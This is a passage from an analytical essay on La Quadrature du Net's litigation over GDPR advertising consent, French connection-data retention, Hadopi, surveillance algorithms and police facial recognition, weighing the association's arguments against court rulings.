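Messaud's article leaves out another way to attack the advertising model, which LQDN had been trying for four years when he wrote it. On 28 May 2018, three days after the GDPR began to apply, the association filed complaints with the CNIL against Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. LQDN said it acted with 12,000 people, but the official notice of the Google decision, the EDPB's *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), says 10,000 people gave it a mandate. The association's public accounts of the complaints do not name Messaud, so the credit belongs to LQDN as a whole.

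The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on certain legal grounds. One is the person's consent, which must be freely given. Another is the company's own "legitimate interests", unless the person's rights outweigh them. La Quadrature du Net's *It's Time to Tackle GAFAM and Their World* (2018) announced that the complaints would rest on consent alone. The association argued that if people cannot use a service without accepting targeted advertising, their consent is worthless and the advertising is illegal. A ruling to that effect would have threatened the source of income that Messaud blames for online conflict.

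The CNIL kept the complaint against Google and sent the others to Ireland and Luxembourg, where the companies had their European bases. It fined Google 50 million euros, but La Quadrature du Net had hoped for a fine closer to the maximum, which it put at 4 billion euros. In *First sanction against Google following our collective complaints* (2019), the association objected that the CNIL had examined only the creation of an account on an Android phone, leaving aside YouTube, Gmail and Google Search, and had not decided whether Google may make advertising a condition of using its services.

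The complaint against Microsoft concerned LinkedIn, the professional network it owns, and led to the clearest success on consent. In October 2024, after an inquiry of more than six years, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined LinkedIn 310 million euros and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. It found that members had not freely consented to LinkedIn using data about them from other companies for targeted advertising. It also rejected LinkedIn's arguments that its legitimate interests or its contract with members justified its use of their own data.

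Amazon received the largest fine, 746 million euros, in July 2021. La Quadrature du Net's *Amazon Fined 746 Million Euros Following Our Collective Legal Action* (2021) presented the decision as a finding that Amazon's advertising lacked free consent. But the later court judgment shows that Amazon had relied on its legitimate interests rather than consent, and that the Luxembourg authority, the CNPD, held that this ground did not justify the processing. The decision still set back targeted advertising, but it did not settle whether a company can require consent as a condition of service.

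On 12 March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the fine. It agreed that Amazon had broken the rules on transparency, users' rights and the legal basis for processing data. But as Paperjam (2026) explains, the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, which the CJEU has required since December 2023 before an authority can impose a fine. The court also found that the CNPD had imposed the fine almost automatically after finding the breaches, without properly considering other measures. It sent the case back to the CNPD, which may impose a new penalty.

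Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) presents the judgment as a victory for the company, while CNPD (2026) emphasises that the court endorsed nearly all of the regulator's approach. Amazon does not have to pay the fine, at least for now. By the hearing in January 2026, it had also changed its practice and was asking users for consent, under arrangements the CNPD accepts as lawful.

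The complaints against Facebook and Apple have produced no known decision. Le Querrec told the deputies in March 2026 that they had made no progress since the transfer to Ireland, and he blamed a structural problem at the Irish authority. By then, almost eight years had passed since LQDN filed its complaint against Facebook, the company at the centre of Messaud's argument.

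## State surveillance through connection data and facial recognition

LQDN's complaints against the five companies concerned data collected for advertising. The association also went to court over data that the French state requires companies to keep. In May 2021, Messaud and Noémie Levain accused the Conseil d'État of deliberately misreading an EU judgment to preserve that requirement.

### What connection data reveals

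Connection data covers who contacted whom, when, for how long, from where and on what device, but not the content of the communication. Operators can also record a phone's location when nobody is using it. A single record reveals little, but a year of records can show where people live, how they move around and whom they see. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found that such data can reveal a person's health, beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation. It considered the resulting profile no less sensitive than the messages themselves.

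French law required phone companies, internet providers and hosts to keep this data on all their users for a year. Police and prosecutors could use it to investigate crime in general. The intelligence services could use it to protect a list of "fundamental interests of the nation", which includes major economic interests, foreign policy, and the prevention of terrorism and collective violence.

### The CJEU's judgment of October 2020

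LQDN and others challenged the decrees behind these duties, and in 2018 the Conseil d'État asked the CJEU what EU law allows. The CJEU had already ruled against blanket retention in 2014 and 2016. On 6 October 2020 it confirmed that states may not make operators keep everyone's traffic and location data as a precaution, even to fight serious crime. Such a rule covers practically the whole population, including people with no link to any offence.

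But the court allowed a state to order operators to keep everyone's data if its national security faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary. The state can renew it if the threat persists, but retention must not become systematic. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards are followed.

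The judgment also allowed several narrower measures:

| Measure | Purposes that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Keeping everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security |
| Keeping traffic and location data only for certain groups of people or areas | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security |
| Keeping everyone's IP addresses | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security |
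| Keeping everyone's identity data | National security, public security and crime of any kind |
| Ordering operators to preserve data they already hold ("quick freeze") | National security and serious crime |

La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance* (2020) called the result a "victory in defeat".

### How the Conseil d'État kept general retention

The French government then asked the Conseil d'État not to apply the judgment, arguing that the CJEU had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused to review whether the CJEU had done so, but claimed the power to check that EU law, as the CJEU interpreted it, would not endanger the French constitution's requirements on security and fighting crime.

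In its ruling of 21 April 2021, the Conseil d'État found that France faced a threat serious enough to trigger the national-security exception. It cited six terrorist attacks in 2020, which killed seven people and injured eleven, and two plots foiled in early 2021. It also cited foreign espionage, sabotage of French companies and the poaching of their experts, and the growing activity of radical groups. Operators could therefore keep storing everyone's data for a year.

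The court accepted that ordinary policing could not justify this retention. But it thought the CJEU's alternative of keeping data only on certain people or areas was unworkable. Telecoms companies had told it that radio signals do not follow predefined boundaries and that their traffic data cannot be sorted by category of person. Even if the companies could limit retention this way, the police would have no past data on a first-time offender or on someone using a prepaid phone for a few days. Singling people out by where they live or work would also breach the constitutional principle of equality.

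The court combined two of the CJEU's exceptions. Operators would keep everyone's data because of the threat to national security, and investigators of serious crime could obtain some of it through a quick freeze.

The Conseil d'État ordered two main changes within six months. The government had to reassess the threat at least once a year and strengthen the role of the CNCTR, the commission that oversees intelligence techniques, whose opinions on surveillance requests were not binding. *Connection data*, the Conseil d'État's summary of the ruling, notes that no prime minister had ever overridden the commission's advice against access to connection data.

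### Messaud and Levain's reply

The website about:intel published the reply, and its author page credits Messaud and Levain. The text fits that attribution, since the writers say "we" when describing what LQDN told the CJEU. It is not known which of the two wrote which part.

They first object that the Conseil d'État defined a threat to national security so broadly that the exception could become permanent. They are largely right. The CJEU meant activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and distinguished them from even serious public disturbances. The poaching of experts is hard to fit into that definition. Terrorism alone might have justified the order in 2021, but the Conseil d'État's longer list of threats makes it easier to justify renewing the order if the terrorist threat declines.

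Messaud and Levain predicted that the government would automatically renew the order to retain connection data every year. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) ordered retention for a year, and the Première ministre's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022) repeated the order. The first renewal fits their prediction, though EU law allows renewal if the threat persists. The yearly decrees also address their criticism that a permanent law cannot count as the time-limited instruction the CJEU required.

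They were less convincing when they accused the court of overstepping its role by assessing the threat itself, a task they thought belonged to Parliament. The CJEU had specifically required a court or an independent body to verify that the threat exists.

Their best objection was that using national-security data in criminal cases would give the police access to the blanket store of data that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had refused to allow for fighting crime. The 2020 judgment was less clear on this than they suggested. It allowed a quick freeze of data that operators already held under other lawful retention orders, but it also said that authorities may in principle use retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping it. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), in an Irish case, settled the question in their favour by ruling that police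 cannot use data kept for national security to investigate crime, even serious crime.

In 2020, the CJEU allowed general retention of IP addresses only for serious purposes, whereas French law covered all offences. The Conseil d'État answered that judges would decide case by case whether an offence was serious enough for investigators to use the addresses. Messaud and Levain replied that this check comes too late, because operators have already stored everyone's addresses. Their reading of the judgment was sound, but the CJEU relaxed its position in 2024.

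Their criticism of intelligence oversight is partly right. They objected that in an emergency the oversight commission (CNCTR) reviews surveillance only after it has begun. The CJEU had accepted a prompt later review of real-time collection in urgent cases, so the delay alone is not a breach. Their stronger point was that the commission could only ask the Conseil d'État to stop an unlawful measure, and could choose not to. They also noted that French law let the intelligence services track a phone's location in real time for any of the "fundamental interests", although the CJEU had limited this to people suspected of involvement in terrorism. By their account, the Conseil d'État refused to discuss that conflict.

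The word "deliberately" goes further than their evidence. They show that the court chose readings that preserved existing practice, but not that it knew those readings were wrong. Another essay on the same site, about:intel (2021), explains the ruling differently, calling it a "legal house of cards" but also a clever attempt to avoid open conflict with the CJEU while gaining time for a political solution. The essay adds that the government had told the court that more than 85 percent of criminal investigations needed connection data.

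The day after the French ruling, Belgium's Constitutional Court took a stricter reading and annulled that country's retention law. The essay warned that this could disrupt Belgian criminal investigations and push the government to ask operators to keep data voluntarily, with less transparency.

Messaud and Levain could have put more emphasis on the six months that the Conseil d'État gave the government to correct the rules. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), national courts may not postpone the effects of finding a general retention duty incompatible with EU law. The Conseil d'État nevertheless told operators to continue keeping the data during that period. It reasoned that the threat justified the retention itself and that only the periodic review was missing.

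### The Hadopi case

LQDN's case against the Hadopi anti-piracy system led the CJEU to reconsider its position on IP addresses. The association and its allies argued that an independent body should approve each Arcom request to identify a subscriber. No known evidence shows what part, if any, Messaud played in the case.

On 30 April 2024 the CJEU rejected the general argument. It held that states may require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight even minor offences, if the providers store them strictly apart from other data. An authority can then match an address to a name without prior approval. The risk to privacy grows when the authority repeatedly links the same person to works they are accused of sharing, since a list of films or books can reveal a lot about them. Before making a third such link, the authority needs approval from a court or an independent body.

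La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the association lost on the principle. The association still won in France because the French system did not meet the new conditions. On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État found that no law required providers to store the data separately for this purpose, and that Arcom could make the third link without outside approval. The culture minister said the four main providers already separated the data, but the court held that practice could not replace a legal duty. It ordered the government to repeal the unlawful parts of the decree. Unlike in 2021, it refused to delay the effects, although the minister had asked for twelve months.

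LQDN says the system is now little more than a "giant spam machine", which is a fair description for minor offences. According to the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy* (2026), Arcom can still send the first two warnings if it establishes that the provider stored the data properly. It cannot identify someone a third time without independent approval, which blocks the usual route to a prosecutor. The government could restore that stage by creating a suitable review. The case weakened Hadopi, but it also left EU law more permissive about keeping IP addresses than when Messaud and Levain wrote.

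### Algorithms that search for suspects

The intelligence services also use connection data to look for people they do not yet suspect. A 2015 law introduced this technique as an experiment, and a law of July 2021 made it permanent. The Sénat's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026) describes the procedure. An intelligence service proposes a pattern of behaviour that might indicate a threat, and a central government unit, the GIC, runs software that looks for the pattern in data passing through operators' networks. The service does not see that data. If the software finds a match, the service must obtain a separate authorisation, after an opinion from the CNCTR, before it can learn whose data it was.

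The CNCTR denies that this is mass surveillance. The services see only a small part of the data, but the software has to check everyone's data to find it. For that reason, the CJEU treated the technique in 2020 as a particularly serious interference with privacy, which only a serious threat to national security can justify. It also required a person to re-examine every match before the authorities act against anyone, because automated analysis makes mistakes.

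In their article, Messaud and Levain objected that the Conseil d'État had treated the threat to France as perpetual, and so had allowed the intelligence services to use the technique on the whole population's data at any time. No known source gives Messaud's view of the later changes.

The technique was originally limited to preventing terrorism. In July 2024 Parliament extended it to national defence and foreign interference, until 1 July 2028. The drug-trafficking law of 2025 would have extended it to organised crime as well. La Quadrature du Net (2025) asked the Conseil constitutionnel to strike down that extension, along with other parts of the law.

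The Conseil constitutionnel did so on 12 June 2025, and also struck down the existing permission, dating from 2021, to use the algorithms on full web addresses (URLs). Unlike a phone number, which shows whom someone called, a URL can show which article they read or what they typed into a search engine. The Conseil held that Parliament had not set sufficient limits on the large-scale analysis of such revealing data.

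The government tried to restore both powers in a military planning bill in April 2026. The bill allowed the algorithms to use two kinds of URL: those that lead to material connected with a threat, and those that there are serious reasons to believe people are using for a threat. The Sénat's example of the second kind is a search containing revealing keywords. The CNCTR would have 45 days to examine a new request involving URLs, compared with 72 hours under the existing rules. The algorithms could be used against organised crime only until July 2029. One objection, made in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, was that the "serious reasons" test invited a very broad interpretation.

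The longer review partly addresses the old complaint about weak oversight, but the test for URLs still leaves much to the services' judgment. The President promulgated the French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) ten days after the Conseil constitutionnel ruled on it. Promulgation alone does not show whether the Conseil struck down the article on algorithms.

### Facial recognition

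Messaud's recorded comments on facial recognition are much shorter. He gave them in about spring 2021 to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France. In its article *Civil liberty groups question facial recognition France tech rollout*, he said the government would want to show its technology to the world "in the hope that it can sell them abroad". The newspaper reported LQDN's concern that the government would showcase the technology at the 2023 Rugby World Cup and the 2024 Paris Olympics. Messaud also claimed that the government had been keen to use real-time facial recognition during the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") protests, but the article gives no evidence for this.

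Some evidence supports the commercial motive. Tréguer's *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* quotes the minister Cédric O, who said in 2019 that France needed to experiment "so that our manufacturers can make progress". O proposed a trial of facial recognition at the Olympics. The prediction about major events was only partly right. A 2023 law for the Games allowed software to detect incidents such as falls, fires and crowd movements on camera, but the government ruled out identifying people by their faces.

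Since 2012 the police have also been able to use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person with photographs in the TAJ, a database of people who have been arrested, suspected or convicted. In 2018 they used it to identify a man whom officers had shot dead after he stabbed one person to death and injured four others in Paris. The Connexion reports 375,747 facial recognition searches in 2019, about 1,030 a day. The number does not show how many searches identified anyone or helped solve a crime.

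French law allows the police to use biometric data without a person's consent only when it is an "absolute necessity". LQDN relied on this test when it asked the Conseil d'État to end facial recognition in the TAJ. The court rejected the challenge in April 2022, accepting that officers could not compare a picture with millions of photographs by hand. That difficulty explains why the police need software to search such a large file, but not why each of a thousand daily searches is absolutely necessary.

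Real-time recognition goes further, because cameras could identify everyone who walks past, including people not suspected of anything. In May 2025 the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced a working group to prepare a legal framework for it. The interior minister, Bruno Retailleau, then called for "highly regulated" use in criminal investigations. The EU's AI Act generally bans police from using real-time recognition, with exceptions that include terrorist threats and the search for suspects in certain serious crimes.

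Tréguer warned that change could come quickly once Parliament agreed, since France already had about 90,000 cameras in public places and nearly 10 million photographs in the TAJ database. When he wrote, after the working group was announced, French police could legally use facial recognition only after the event, in judicial investigations and with that database. No later French law authorising real-time use is known.
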